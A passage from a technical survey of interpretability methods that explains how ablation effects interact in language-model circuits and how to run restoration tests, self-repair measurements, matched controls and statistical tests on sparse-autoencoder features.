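Another version of the mediation test leaves $U$ in place and gives $D$ the activations it would have without $U$. In the film review, $u$ and $d$ are then both 1, so the margin is 1.5 and the drop is 2.0, which agrees with the restoration test. The two versions can disagree completely in a nonlinear circuit. For example, let $d = u = 2$ and let the margin be the product $ud = 4$. Removing $u$ while holding $d$ at 2 lowers the margin by 4, so none of the effect seems to pass through $d$. Keeping $u$ and setting $d$ to 0 also lowers the margin by 4, which makes the whole effect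 seem to pass through $d$. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, summarises a general result by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that explains this disagreement: the indirect effect that mediation analysis attributes to a component contains an interaction term, which is negligible only when the model is close to linear around the activations in question.

### Interactions that come from the scale

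The interaction also depends on whether the effect is measured in logits or in probability. Suppose two independent features each add 2 logits to a two-label classifier's margin. Ablating either one lowers the margin by 2 logits and ablating both lowers it by 4, so the interaction in logits is zero. In probability, the interaction depends on the starting margin.

| Starting margin | Drop in probability, one feature removed | Both removed | Interaction |
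|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.48 | +0.28 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.48 | −0.28 |

Measured by probability, the same two features therefore look like backups for each other when the decision is confident and like steps in series when it is borderline. This happens because probability is a curved function of the margin. From a margin of 4 logits, losing the first 2 lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.88, and losing the next 2 lowers it to 0.50.

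This problem is worse for label flips and accuracy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that ablating either of two neurons in the digit classifier caused no errors on sixes, but ablating both caused errors on more than half of them. The neurons could really be backing each other up, but two independent neurons could produce the same result, as with the accuracies from the profession classifier.

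*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that ablation effects on the loss need not add up either, because cross-entropy is a nonlinear function of the logits. The paper split the contribution of each of 50 influential features in Pythia-6.9B into a part along the activations' main direction of variation and a part at right angles to it. Summed over the features, removing these parts separately raised the loss by 0.69 and 1.55 nats. Removing the whole contributions raised it by 1.99 nats, less than the sum of the two separate increases.

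The margin avoids these curves, but it has its own kink when there are more than two labels. Suppose a news classifier gives sports a logit of 5 and business and science a logit of 1 each. One feature holds the business logit down by 2, and another does the same for science. Removing either feature raises a rival to 3 and lowers the margin by 2. Removing both also lowers it by 2, because the margin depends only on the strongest rival. The interaction is −2, even though the features are unrelated. Measured against business alone, the margin drops by 2 without the first feature, 0 without the second and 2 without both, so the interaction is zero. It therefore makes sense to compute the interaction separately for each rival label.

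### Interactions that come from the network

Even on the right scale, a network's own nonlinearity complicates the result. Let $m(s, t)$ be the margin after removing a fraction $s$ of the upstream activations and a fraction $t$ of the downstream ones. Then

$$I = -\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,ds\,dt .$$

The integrand is the rate at which removing more of $U$ changes the effect of removing $D$. In the film review, $m(s,t) = (1-t)\,[2(1-s) + 1] + 0.5(1-s)$, so the mixed derivative is 2 everywhere and $I = -2$. Every equation in that circuit is linear, but there is still an interaction because ablation multiplies $d$ by $1-t$, and $d$ depends on $u$.

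In a real transformer, other things contribute to the integral as well. A normalisation layer divides each vector by a measure of its length, so removing any feature rescales all the others. An MLP responds differently to a change depending on what else is present, and attention weights shift. Khemais worked out the exact interaction for the simplest case, an attention head and the MLP of the same layer. If $r$ is the vector after attention, $\eta$ the part that ablating the head removes, and $g$ the normalisation and MLP together, the MLP's output changes by

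$$g(r - \eta) - g(r).$$

A calculation that treats the two components as independent omits this term. For components in different layers, there is also a remainder. The paper gives it as a double integral like the one above but has no bound on its size yet, so an experimenter can't yet use the theory to work out how much of $I$ to attribute to nonlinearity. In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, three of the five circuits had a measurable interaction.

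The interaction can also depend heavily on the strength of the intervention. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) applied the same formula to two rows of feed-forward weights in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences. Fully ablating the rows gave an interaction of +2.01, while partially suppressing them at a setting of 0.5 gave +0.05. If the interaction were proportional to the product of the two intervention strengths, halving both would have left a quarter of it, about 0.50. Most of the interaction therefore appeared only as the intervention approached full ablation. For a text classifier, this would be a reason to repeat the test with partial ablation before calling two sets backups.

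How large are such departures from additivity in SAE features? Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured them within single layers. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one token, kept or removed them in 384 random combinations and recorded the model's response $g(S)$ to each combination $S$ of features that stayed in place. The SAE additivity residual is the share of the variance in these responses that the best additive model leaves unexplained:

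$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\min_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[(g(S) - a(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\big(g(S)\big)},$$

where $a$ ranges over all models that give each feature a fixed effect. For the "either is enough" circuit, the responses to the four combinations are 0, 2, 2 and 2. Their variance is 0.75 and the best additive model has a mean squared error of 0.25, so the residual is one third.

Ma and colleagues prove that the residual is zero if the rest of the model is linear apart from a constant. All the features belong to one layer, so none can act through another, and the residual reflects only nonlinearity. Because the residual is squared, it doesn't show whether features reinforce or replace one another.

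The median residual over prompts was positive in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, but often small. On subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it was 0.022. In the 18 main settings, additive models fitted on 256 of the feature combinations ranked the other 128 almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for every pair of features raised this to 0.996. The residual also depends on the features chosen as units. When Ma and colleagues randomly rotated the 16 directions within the space they span, the median residual for agreement in Mistral-7B rose to 0.120.

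Additivity failed much more clearly when they steered Llama-3.1-8B with combinations of 16 published feature directions and measured its answers to 1,400 exam questions. The additive model left 0.642 of the variance unexplained and had a rank correlation of 0.587, compared with 0.389 and 0.779 for the pairwise model. Steering can push activations further from their usual values than removing active features does, which may account for part of the difference. Consistent with this, halving the contributions they removed in the main experiments reduced the residual in eight of nine settings.

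These results are fairly encouraging for small ablations in late layers, where $N$ is likely to be small and $I$ easier to interpret. The residual was larger in earlier layers in eight of nine comparisons, which is a problem for upstream sets. The experiments also changed features at only one token, but an upstream set may need ablating throughout the text.

### Restoring downstream features in emotion inference

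*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) comes closest to the full design on a classification task. Shu, Singh and ElSherief gave seven language models short texts whose writers had labelled their own emotion, followed by a prompt asking which emotion the text implied. The dataset has 9,870 texts. They compared only the logits of six labels: anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust.

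They looked for features at the final token, using SAEs on the residual stream of every layer. They first kept features that were strongly active on texts with a given emotion, then ablated these one at a time and selected the ones that affected particular emotions much more than others. Finally, they ablated the top features together, adding more until the combined effect levelled off. This left an average of 3.3 features per layer and emotion.

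For each emotion, they paired the selected features in one layer with those in the next layer that had any. They ran the model unchanged, with the upstream set ablated, with the downstream set ablated, and with the upstream set ablated while the downstream set kept its original activations. The recovery ratio is

$$\frac{D_U - D_R}{D_U},$$

which would be 0.8 in the film review. The table averages the results over models. The drops are in logits.

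| Emotion | Upstream drop | Downstream drop | Regained by restoration | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 1.45 | 1.73 | 1.26 | 91% |
| Anger | 0.93 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 80% |
| Joy | 1.29 | 1.54 | 1.01 | 80% |
| Surprise | 1.38 | 1.57 | 1.11 | 77% |
| Sadness | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.85 | 76% |
| Disgust | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.61 | 65% |

Ablating the upstream features also weakened the downstream ones for every model and emotion. Together with the recovery, this is good evidence that edges connect the two sets and that most of the upstream features' effect on the logit passes through the downstream ones. Disgust had the lowest recovery in most models, ranging from 51 to 75 per cent. This fits the study's finding that the models spread disgust over many weak features, so a selected set probably misses more of the routes.

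For fear, the range was 73 to 105 per cent. The 105 per cent probably comes from averaging ratios, since the average loss in that model was 0.99 logits and restoration regained 0.98, or 99 per cent. In other cases, a figure above 100 could mean that the upstream features also oppose the label by some other route.

Some caution is needed in applying these numbers to the classifier's decisions, because Shu and colleagues measured the emotion's logit, not its margin over the strongest rival. This matters most for disgust, because disgust and anger share more features than any other pair of emotions. Ablating a shared feature lowers both logits, so the margin between them may barely change. The residual stream also carries earlier directions forward, so some downstream features may be copies of upstream ones rather than the result of further computation. The study did not restore comparable features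 outside the selected sets, which would have shown how much recovery to expect from restoring any active features in that layer.

The study didn't include joint ablation, but its averages imply a prediction. For fear, the part of the upstream effect that doesn't pass through the downstream set is 1.45 − 1.26 = 0.19. If that part is the same whether the downstream features are present or absent, the joint drop should be 1.73 + 0.19 = 1.92 and the interaction −1.26. A much larger joint drop would mean that each set also compensates for the loss of the other, which restoration alone can't detect.

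### Backups that appear only after damage

Ablating upstream features can cause only a small drop even when they are important, because later parts of the network may compensate for their loss. Researchers call this self-repair. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, on the task from the RelP tests, where the model must pick the recipient from two names. Three attention heads normally copy the right name to the output. Eight others are documented backups, which do little until the first three stop working.

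In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured both groups. The original margin between the two names was 2.57. Ablating the three main heads lowered it by 0.28, ablating the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, and ablating all eleven lowered it by 1.30. The interaction is therefore 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. For a random set of the same number of heads, the joint effect was close to the sum of the separate effects.

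They also ablated the main heads while freezing the backups at their original outputs, which is the restoration test applied to a backup. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the restoration drop is about 0.28 + 0.57 = 0.85. Putting these figures into the formula for $N$ gives 1.30 − 0.30 − 0.85 = 0.15. On this estimate, the backups' response to the damage accounts for 0.57 of the 0.72 interaction, and other nonlinear effects account for the remaining 0.15. The split is rough because the freezing covered only the final token and its effect varied between sets of prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

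The documented backup heads account for only about half of the compensation at this level. When the main heads were ablated, the backups' direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.16. Some of these other heads had presumably been lowering the correct name's margin and now lowered it less.

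Dormant backups are hard to find in the intact model. In the "recruited backup" circuit above, $d$ is inactive at first, so with a zero baseline its ablation effect and its attribution score are both zero. A circuit built from such scores can't include it. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model.

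Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each candidate twice, once with the main set in place and once after removing it. For a set $S$ and a candidate $c$, the score is

$$\mathrm{comp}_c(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{c \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_c),$$

where $\delta z_c$ is the change in the output logits from ablating $c$ alone, and $\delta z_{c \mid S}$ is the further change from ablating $c$ when $S$ is already gone. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change by its variance over the vocabulary, weighted by the original token probabilities and averaged over prompts. Candidates whose effect grows get positive scores. The connection with the three-way design is close, because the growth in the downstream drop, $(D_{UD} - D_U) - D_D$, is the interaction itself.

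Starting from the three main heads, the score ranked a documented backup above another head 94.1 per cent of the time. The figure was 66.5 per cent for the best score computed in the intact model and 75.8 per cent for the size of a head's effect after the removal, without the comparison. To test whether other damage of this size would work as well, the researchers searched 5,000 random trios of heads and kept the 16 most similar to the real one in depth and effect on the output. Starting from these trios, the method did worse than chance, at about 40 per cent.

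One kind of self-repair happens without backups, because later normalisation layers rescale what remains after an ablation. When Gong and colleagues kept the normalisation factors at their original values, the documented backups retained about 80 per cent of their growth and the ranking improved to 98.3 per cent. Rescaling had therefore worsened the ranking but hadn't produced the backups.

The method is less well established beyond this one circuit. In twelve tests covering four mechanisms, its scores correlated positively with the measured repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Someone must also supply the main set, and adding heads that don't belong there makes the results worse. The ranking figure was 92 per cent with one wrong head and 74 per cent with four.

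Gong and colleagues tested attention heads, but there is much less evidence about backups among SAE features. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) ablated features that are active for particular names on the same GPT-2 task. Removing one lowered the margin by an average of 0.67 logits when its name was the answer and had almost no effect otherwise. The paper also removed several at once, found that the features contribute but aren't necessary, and concluded that the network has redundant pathways. This joint ablation is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be right. If each feature serves one name, removing ten of them takes away only about one relevant feature per prompt, so we should expect little extra damage.

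*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studied a model of single-cell biology and found the opposite pattern from the backup heads. Ablating two SAE features from the same biological pathway had a median effect of 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and none of 20 pairs had a joint effect above the sum. The interaction is negative because the features overlap in their effects on later features. The paper calls this redundancy, but other researchers use that word for backups, where the joint effect is larger than the sum. It is therefore safer to report the sign of $I$ than to use the word.

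One way to look for backups in a text classifier is to compute attribution scores for all later features before and after ablating the upstream set, then rank the features by how much their scores grow. Gong and colleagues tried a similar gradient-based comparison on attention heads, and it scored 93.8 per cent, nearly as high as their own method. In the film review, the search might find a feature for "recommendation to the reader" that is inactive on the original text and supports the positive label only after the praise feature is ablated. Such a feature would belong in an account of how the classifier responds to ablation, but it played no part in the original decision.

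## Matched controls

All the tests so far depend on margin drops, which mean little without a comparison. Removing any strongly active features disturbs the later layers, so the margin can fall even if the features had nothing to do with the label. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* reports that in Gemma-2-2B, ablating features that were merely about as active as the ones under study lowered accuracy from 100 per cent to between 92 and 99 per cent, depending on the task and the SAE.

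A control is a comparison set that the experimenter ablates in the same way as the set being tested. Each kind of control rules out a different rival explanation.

### Random features of equal number

The simplest control removes the same number of randomly chosen features, to test whether removing any set of that size would have the same effect. This control is weak in practice because most randomly chosen features are inactive on any given text, as in the profession classifier.

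Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used random feature sets of equal size as a control in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, a study of how three language models process stories. On 13,530 short texts, they identified features whose average activation had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with how narrative the text was. They then ablated all these features together on 394 other texts and measured the rise in next-token loss. The rise correlated with narrativity at 0.83 to 0.86. For the random sets, the correlation was 0.01 to 0.07, averaged over ten sets per model.

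The random sets were drawn from the full pool of features, including the targeted ones. This probably made little difference, because the targeted features were at most 0.6 per cent of the pool. A random set of 2,529 features in Gemma would contain about 15 of them. Any overlap also makes the controls more like the targeted set, which makes a difference harder to detect. Overlap would matter more in a small pool. If 200 features are active on a text and the circuit has 40 of them, a random set of 40 would contain 8 circuit features on average.

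A bigger problem is that the random features are not matched to the targeted ones on activity. The targeted features must be active on many texts, or their activations could hardly correlate with narrativity at 0.5. Random features may have so little effect on any text that there is almost no rise in loss to correlate with anything.

### Features with similar activity

A stricter control compares the circuit's features with other features from the same layer that are active about as often and as strongly. This rules out the explanation that the circuit's features matter only because they are highly active. Matching the layer is important because a change in an early layer passes through more computation before it reaches the output.

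*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared features tied to a single token with five controls each, matched on magnitude and ablated at the same positions. Ablating the single-token features damaged that token's logit more than ablating the controls, which had almost no effect. The difference was largest among the features with the strongest activations, but it held even among the weakest quarter. This is good evidence that magnitude alone doesn't explain the damage. But the controls came from features that weren't tied to a single token, so there was little reason to expect ablating them to affect that token's logit.

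The same limitation applies to *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), which tested whether features affect the concepts that their activity suggests. The concept was the next token before which a feature was unusually active. For a feature $f$ with concept $C$, the test statistic was

$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}]},$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the rise in prediction loss at positions involving the concept and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ the rise elsewhere. A feature passed if $S_f$ exceeded 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ was positive. Each feature had up to three controls from the same layer with similar frequency and magnitude but a different main concept. Of 405 features in two small Pythia models, 45 per cent passed, compared with 0.5 per cent of controls.

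So the ablations rarely produced a concept-specific effect by accident. The test may still have missed such an effect in the other 55 per cent of features. To check, the researchers used positive controls, interventions that should succeed if the test works. They removed the direction that most directly raises the concept token's logit. In the smaller model, the test detected 90 per cent of these directions, and 40 per cent of the real features passed. In the larger model, the positive controls often had the wrong relative effect, so failed tests there are hard to interpret.

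When an experimenter removes several features at once, controls matched one by one may still change the vector by a different amount. The total change is $\sum_i f_i v_i$, and its length depends on the angles between the directions $v_i$. Removing two features with unit-length directions and activations of 3 subtracts a vector of length 6 if they point the same way, but only about 4.2 if they are perpendicular.

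Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, ran language models on questions with and without written reasoning and found the SAE features active at the answer position in both runs. Ablating these shared features in the run without reasoning lowered the answer's probability. Ablating the same number of features that were active in only one run had an effect close to zero, even when the removed vectors had matching lengths.

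Removing the features shared by the two runs had a slightly smaller effect than removing the same number of the most strongly active features. Wang and colleagues conclude that reuse across the two runs matters about as much as activation strength. The comparison can't establish this if the two sets contain mostly the same features. Strong activation could explain why a feature appears in both runs and also why removing it matters.

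### Nine features and twenty control sets

The in-context experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* is a clearer example of matching whole sets. It uses four tasks in which Gemma-2-2B must follow a pattern given in the prompt. In one, a small classification task, the prompt assigns labels to groups of trigger words, such as the label "find" to the group "produce" and "smell", and the model must label a new list that contains one group among distractors. The other tasks are copying a word from an earlier sequence, applying a rule about made-up categories, and translating a word.

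For each task, the researchers built 50,000 prompts that the model answered correctly. They selected features that were active at the final token on at least 90 per cent of all prompts and consistently active across groups of related prompts. They then ablated the selected features together at that token, keeping the error term. For comparison, they ablated 20 other feature sets of the same size, matched on how often the features were active and on their average strength.

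The table shows accuracy in per cent after ablating the selected features, followed by a slash and the average for the controls. The number of features is in brackets. A Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7 / 98.3 (5) | 65.1 / 95.7 (5) | 64.3 / 95.8 (4) |
| Word labels | 76.5 / 93.4 (25) | 18.4 / 93.6 (9) | 19.9 / 94.7 (14) |
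| Rule completion | 71.3 / 94.4 (78) | 47.1 / 95.7 (22) | 17.9 / 92.1 (20) |
| Translation | 89.9 / 98.7 (27) | 72.9 / 98.2 (14) | 66.0 / 97.5 (16) |

Removing the selected features harmed performance more than removing the matched controls in all 12 cases. In the word-label task, removing nine TopK features cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing the controls left it at an average of 93.6 per cent. The general disturbance caused by removing features is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The result applies to the set as a whole, with no claim that every feature in it is necessary.

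The matching can't have been exact, though. The researchers had selected nearly every feature that was active on at least 90 per cent of prompts, so few equally common features remained to serve as controls. Matching is generally difficult when it uses the same property as the selection rule. The result also doesn't show whether the nine features identify the right label or support something that every answer in this format needs.

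### Features that predict the label equally well

A text classifier has many features that carry information about the label, and perhaps removing any of them would lower the margin. To rule this out, the controls should match the circuit's features on correlation with the label as well as activity. For the film review, a control for "strong praise" would be another feature outside the circuit that is equally active and equally common in positive reviews.

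The probe-only features of Tiwari and colleagues come close to such a control, although they weren't matched on activity. Guo and colleagues found that feature sets chosen by gradient have larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, which suggests that a circuit built from attribution scores would often pass this comparison. Passing would show that the features matter more than their correlation with the label would suggest, but it wouldn't show how they act on one another.

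Matching this closely can give misleading results. Suppose 12 features in one layer detect praise, and six of them pass the threshold for inclusion in the circuit. The best matches for those six are the other six. Ablating either group might lower the margin by the same amount, so the circuit would look no better than its control, even though the control is part of the same mechanism and the circuit is incomplete.

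Excluding every candidate control that affects the margin makes the test pointless, because the remaining controls have no effect by construction. It is safer to exclude features by meaning, as *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* does by requiring a different main concept. Reporting several controls, from loosely to tightly matched, also helps. If the circuit's advantage disappears only under the tightest matching, the experimenter can check whether those controls are praise features too.

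### Controls for a pair of sets

A claim about an edge needs controls for both ends. Let $U'$ be a matched control for the upstream set $U$, and $D'$ one for the downstream set $D$. The experimenter repeats the three ablations and the restoration test with the pairs $(U, D')$, $(U', D)$ and $(U', D')$. The table extends the film review example with invented margin drops.

| Pair | Upstream drop | Downstream drop | Joint drop | Interaction | Share recovered by restoration |
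|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U$ and $D$ | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | −2.0 | 80% |
| $U$ and $D'$ | 2.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | −0.1 | 4% |
| $U'$ and $D$ | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.3 | −0.1 | 25% |
| $U'$ and $D'$ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0% |

Here only the real pair has a large interaction and a high recovery, which supports an edge from $U$ to $D$. If restoring $D'$ had also recovered most of the effect of removing $U$, the upstream features would be acting through much of the later layer, with no reason to draw the edge to $D$ in particular. If $D$ had also mediated most of the effect of $U'$, it might respond to any upstream disturbance.

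The interactions in the third row are easy to misread because ablating $U'$ lowers the margin by only 0.4. Unless other routes offset the loss, at most 0.4 of support can be lost through $D$, so the interaction would be small even if all the influence of $U'$ passed through $D$. The share recovered is a fairer comparison, though it becomes unstable when the upstream drop is close to zero. Another option is to choose controls whose separate drop is similar to the real set's, as Gong and colleagues did with random trios of attention heads. But a control that moves the margin as much as the real set is more likely to belong to the circuit, so the risk of over-matching returns.

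### Matched texts

The comparison can also test the same features on different texts. This checks whether the features reflect something all the texts share, such as their topic or format. For example, ablating the praise feature should lower the margin for "positive" on a review that calls the acting superb. It should have much less effect on the same review with "dreadful" in place of "superb".

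Liu and colleagues wrote 450 pairs of prompts that differed only in the genre requested, such as a story about a teacher and an explanation about a teacher. They also used a benchmark of elementary science questions as a non-narrative control. Ablating the narrative features reduced performance on story completion and questions about stories more than random ablation did, without comparable harm on the science questions. This makes general damage to the model a less likely explanation for the drop on story tasks.

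It is hard to change one property of a text and nothing else. In Palit and colleagues' study, for example, the polite paraphrases of toxic sentences removed offensive words as well as hostile intent. If ablating features changes the classifier's output for only one text in such a pair, the features respond to some difference between the texts, but it may not be the difference the experimenter meant to test.

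### How many control sets are enough

With $k$ control sets, the simplest test ranks the real set's margin drop among theirs. If $b$ controls have a drop at least as large as the real one, the one-sided p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{k + 1} .$$

If the real set were another draw from the same pool as the $k$ controls, each of the $k+1$ ranks would be equally likely. With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/21$, or about 0.048, no matter how far the real set outperforms them. A p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 controls. The narrative study used ten random sets per model, so its p-value for each model can't be lower than $1/11$, or about 0.091.

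Because of this limit, reporting the size of the gap is also important. In the word-label task, the 20 TopK controls had a standard deviation of 4.0 points. One value among 20 cannot lie more than about 4.4 standard deviations from their mean, so accuracy must have stayed above 75 per cent with every control, compared with 18.4 per cent with the selected features. By the same calculation, the selected set must have ranked worst in at least 11 of the 12 cases.

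The study's own p-values are much smaller, but neither comes from comparing the selected features with the controls, which is the comparison that matters here. The p-value for the selected features, below $10^{-300}$, comes from comparing accuracy before and after the ablation. On 50,000 prompts, a control that reduced accuracy to 93.6 per cent would also give a p-value below $10^{-300}$. The p-value for the controls, $4.7 \times 10^{-7}$, is consistent with a test of whether their average accuracy was below 100 per cent.

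### Selection on one set of texts, testing on another

Controls can't correct for selection if the experimenter searched for the circuit's features but not for the controls. Suppose that 1,000 features have no effect and that their measured effects are independent random noise. The largest measured effect will average about 3.2 standard errors above zero. A circuit made of the features with the largest measured effects would beat random controls on the same texts, but its advantage would disappear on new ones.

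The remedy is to select the circuit on one group of texts and test it on another. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on 1,755 others. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used separate data to train the SAE, link features to concepts and test the effects. In the in-context experiment, the researchers selected features by how often they were active rather than by their effect on accuracy, so selection was less likely to inflate the result.

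Another safeguard is to run the whole search on a network that cannot contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis flagged regions as responding to social emotions. The paper ran a similar analysis on a BERT model with random weights, using 300 film-review sentences. Some of the model's internal components correlated with sentiment at $p < 0.05$, and a probe predicted sentiment at better than a trivial level. The probe may have succeeded because random weights still give different words different vectors.

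The equivalent test for a circuit is to randomise the classifier's weights, train new SAEs and repeat the search. If the resulting circuit scores about as well as the original, the original score is poor evidence that training produced the mechanism. The paper calls this a low bar, since a circuit can pass and still be the wrong explanation. Less drastic versions randomise only one block or use a partly trained model.

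Testing many circuits creates a similar problem, because 100 circuits that are no better than their controls would produce about five p-values below 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false positive. For 12 tests, the threshold is 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, and a rank test needs at least 239 control sets to reach it.

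The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. It sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest position $i$ whose p-value is at most $0.05\,i/m$, and accepts every result up to that position. Guo and colleagues applied it separately to each task. If the real set beat all 20 controls in each of 12 tests, every p-value would be 1/21, or about 0.048, and the procedure would accept all 12 results because 0.048 is below 0.05. But if one control matched the real set in a single test, that test's p-value would rise to 2/21, the threshold for the other 11 would be about 0.046, and none of the 12 would pass. Twenty controls are therefore too few for a study of many circuits, even with this less strict procedure.

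### Formal hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Their nodes are attention heads and MLPs, not SAE features, and a circuit is a set of edges between them. They defined three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random text.
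- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance should be statistically independent of the full model's.
- **Minimality:** every edge should matter. The researchers add random paths to the circuit, remove an edge from each path, and use the resulting changes to judge how much an unnecessary edge matters.

The two more flexible tests compare the circuit with random circuits. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than random circuits do, and the partial necessity test checks whether removing it does more damage than removing a random one. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and required evidence that the real one would beat at least 90 per cent of all such circuits. At the 5 per cent level, it has to beat 96 of the 100. This claim is stricter than the rank test's, and 20 controls could never be enough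 to establish it, because a circuit that beats exactly 90 per cent of random circuits would beat all 20 about 12 per cent of the time.

The tests covered two circuits that researchers had built into small models and four that they had found in trained ones. The last two columns show partial necessity results, with random circuits of the same size drawn either from the rest of the model or from the whole model.

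| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Against the rest of the model | Against the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in circuits (two) | Pass | Pass | Pass | – | – |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Choosing between two names | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming a variable in code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

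The four discovered circuits are clearly better than random ones, but none passes all three strict tests. The circuits for names and years contain unnecessary edges: Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the edges from the names circuit and 50 per cent from the years circuit with little loss of faithfulness. The circuit for code documentation fails only when the random circuits come from the whole model, perhaps because the model is so small that random circuits can share many of the discovered circuit's edges.

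Passing the strict tests is weaker evidence than it appears. Equivalence and independence are the null hypotheses, so a circuit passes when the data don't reject them, which is more likely with few texts. The Bonferroni correction in the minimality test also makes passing easier, because a stricter threshold makes unnecessary edges harder to detect. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real failures.

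Their results also show that matched texts can distort a comparison between circuits. They replaced activations with ones from a similar text, such as one with the starting year changed from 1973 to 1901 so that almost any later year would be correct. For the names and years tasks, replacing the entire model's activations did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. One likely reason is that replacing everything gives the model's normal answer to the altered text, whereas replacing part of the network mixes activations from two texts, which never happens normally. The pattern disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros instead.

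To apply these tests to SAE circuits, researchers would also need to match the random circuits on activity. Because Shi and colleagues replace the input along one edge at a time instead of ablating whole features, they can compare two graphs that contain the same nodes but connect them differently.

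## Readout paths and shared structure

A set of features can have a larger effect than its matched controls, and a high recovery in the restoration test, while having little to do with the label. For example, a feature that the network needs to process any news article would pass both tests on sports articles. It is therefore useful to distinguish readout paths from shared structure. Features on a readout path carry evidence for one decision to the classifier's output. Shared structure consists of features whose removal affects the decision being explained, but also many other decisions or language processing in general.

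Both terms have other meanings in the literature. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) use "readout" for a separate classifier that they fit to a few SAE features, whether or not the language model uses those features. Tiwari and colleagues use it for a linear probe, and they call features "shared" when those features rank high in two lists. Palit and colleagues use "shared" for features that appear in both the probe's graph and the next token's graph. A feature can be shared in either sense and still matter to only one decision.

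### Two sets with the same effect on sports

A hypothetical news classifier labels texts as sports, business, science or world news. An experimenter ablates set A, then set B, and records how much the margin for each text's own label falls.

| Ablated set | Margin drop on sports texts | Average margin drop on other texts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Tests on sports texts alone can't distinguish the two sets, even with joint ablation. Suppose that in each set, ablating the upstream part lowers the sports margin by 1.8, ablating the downstream part lowers it by 1.9, and ablating both lowers it by 2.0. The interaction is then 2.0 − 1.8 − 1.9 = −1.7 for both sets, and restoration may recover the same share. These results show how the two parts depend on each other when the text is about sport, but not whether other decisions also depend on them. B would also have a larger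 effect than its matched controls if those controls are equally active features that affect no decision.

B can't support every label at once if its features feed directly into a linear output layer and are equally active on every text. Ablating them then subtracts a fixed amount $c_k$ from the logit of each label $k$. For the label with the smallest $c_k$, every rival loses at least as much as the label itself, so its margin stays the same or rises.

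A set that lowers every margin must therefore work in some other way. It might influence later computation, for instance by controlling how much information attention moves from the content words to the position where the decision is read. Or B might be a mixture of features for sport, companies and experiments, each active on its own kind of text, in which case it contains several readout paths and no shared structure. Ablating its features one at a time would reveal this.

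### Other labels, other tasks and the next word

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* turned the comparison with other labels into a standard score, called targeted probe perturbation. The researchers train a probe for each class, ablate the features that contribute most to one class's probe, and measure the accuracy of all the probes. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) writes the score for a target class $t$ as

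$$\mathrm{TPP}(t) = [\text{drop in accuracy for } t] - [\text{mean drop in accuracy for the other classes}],$$

which is then averaged over target classes.

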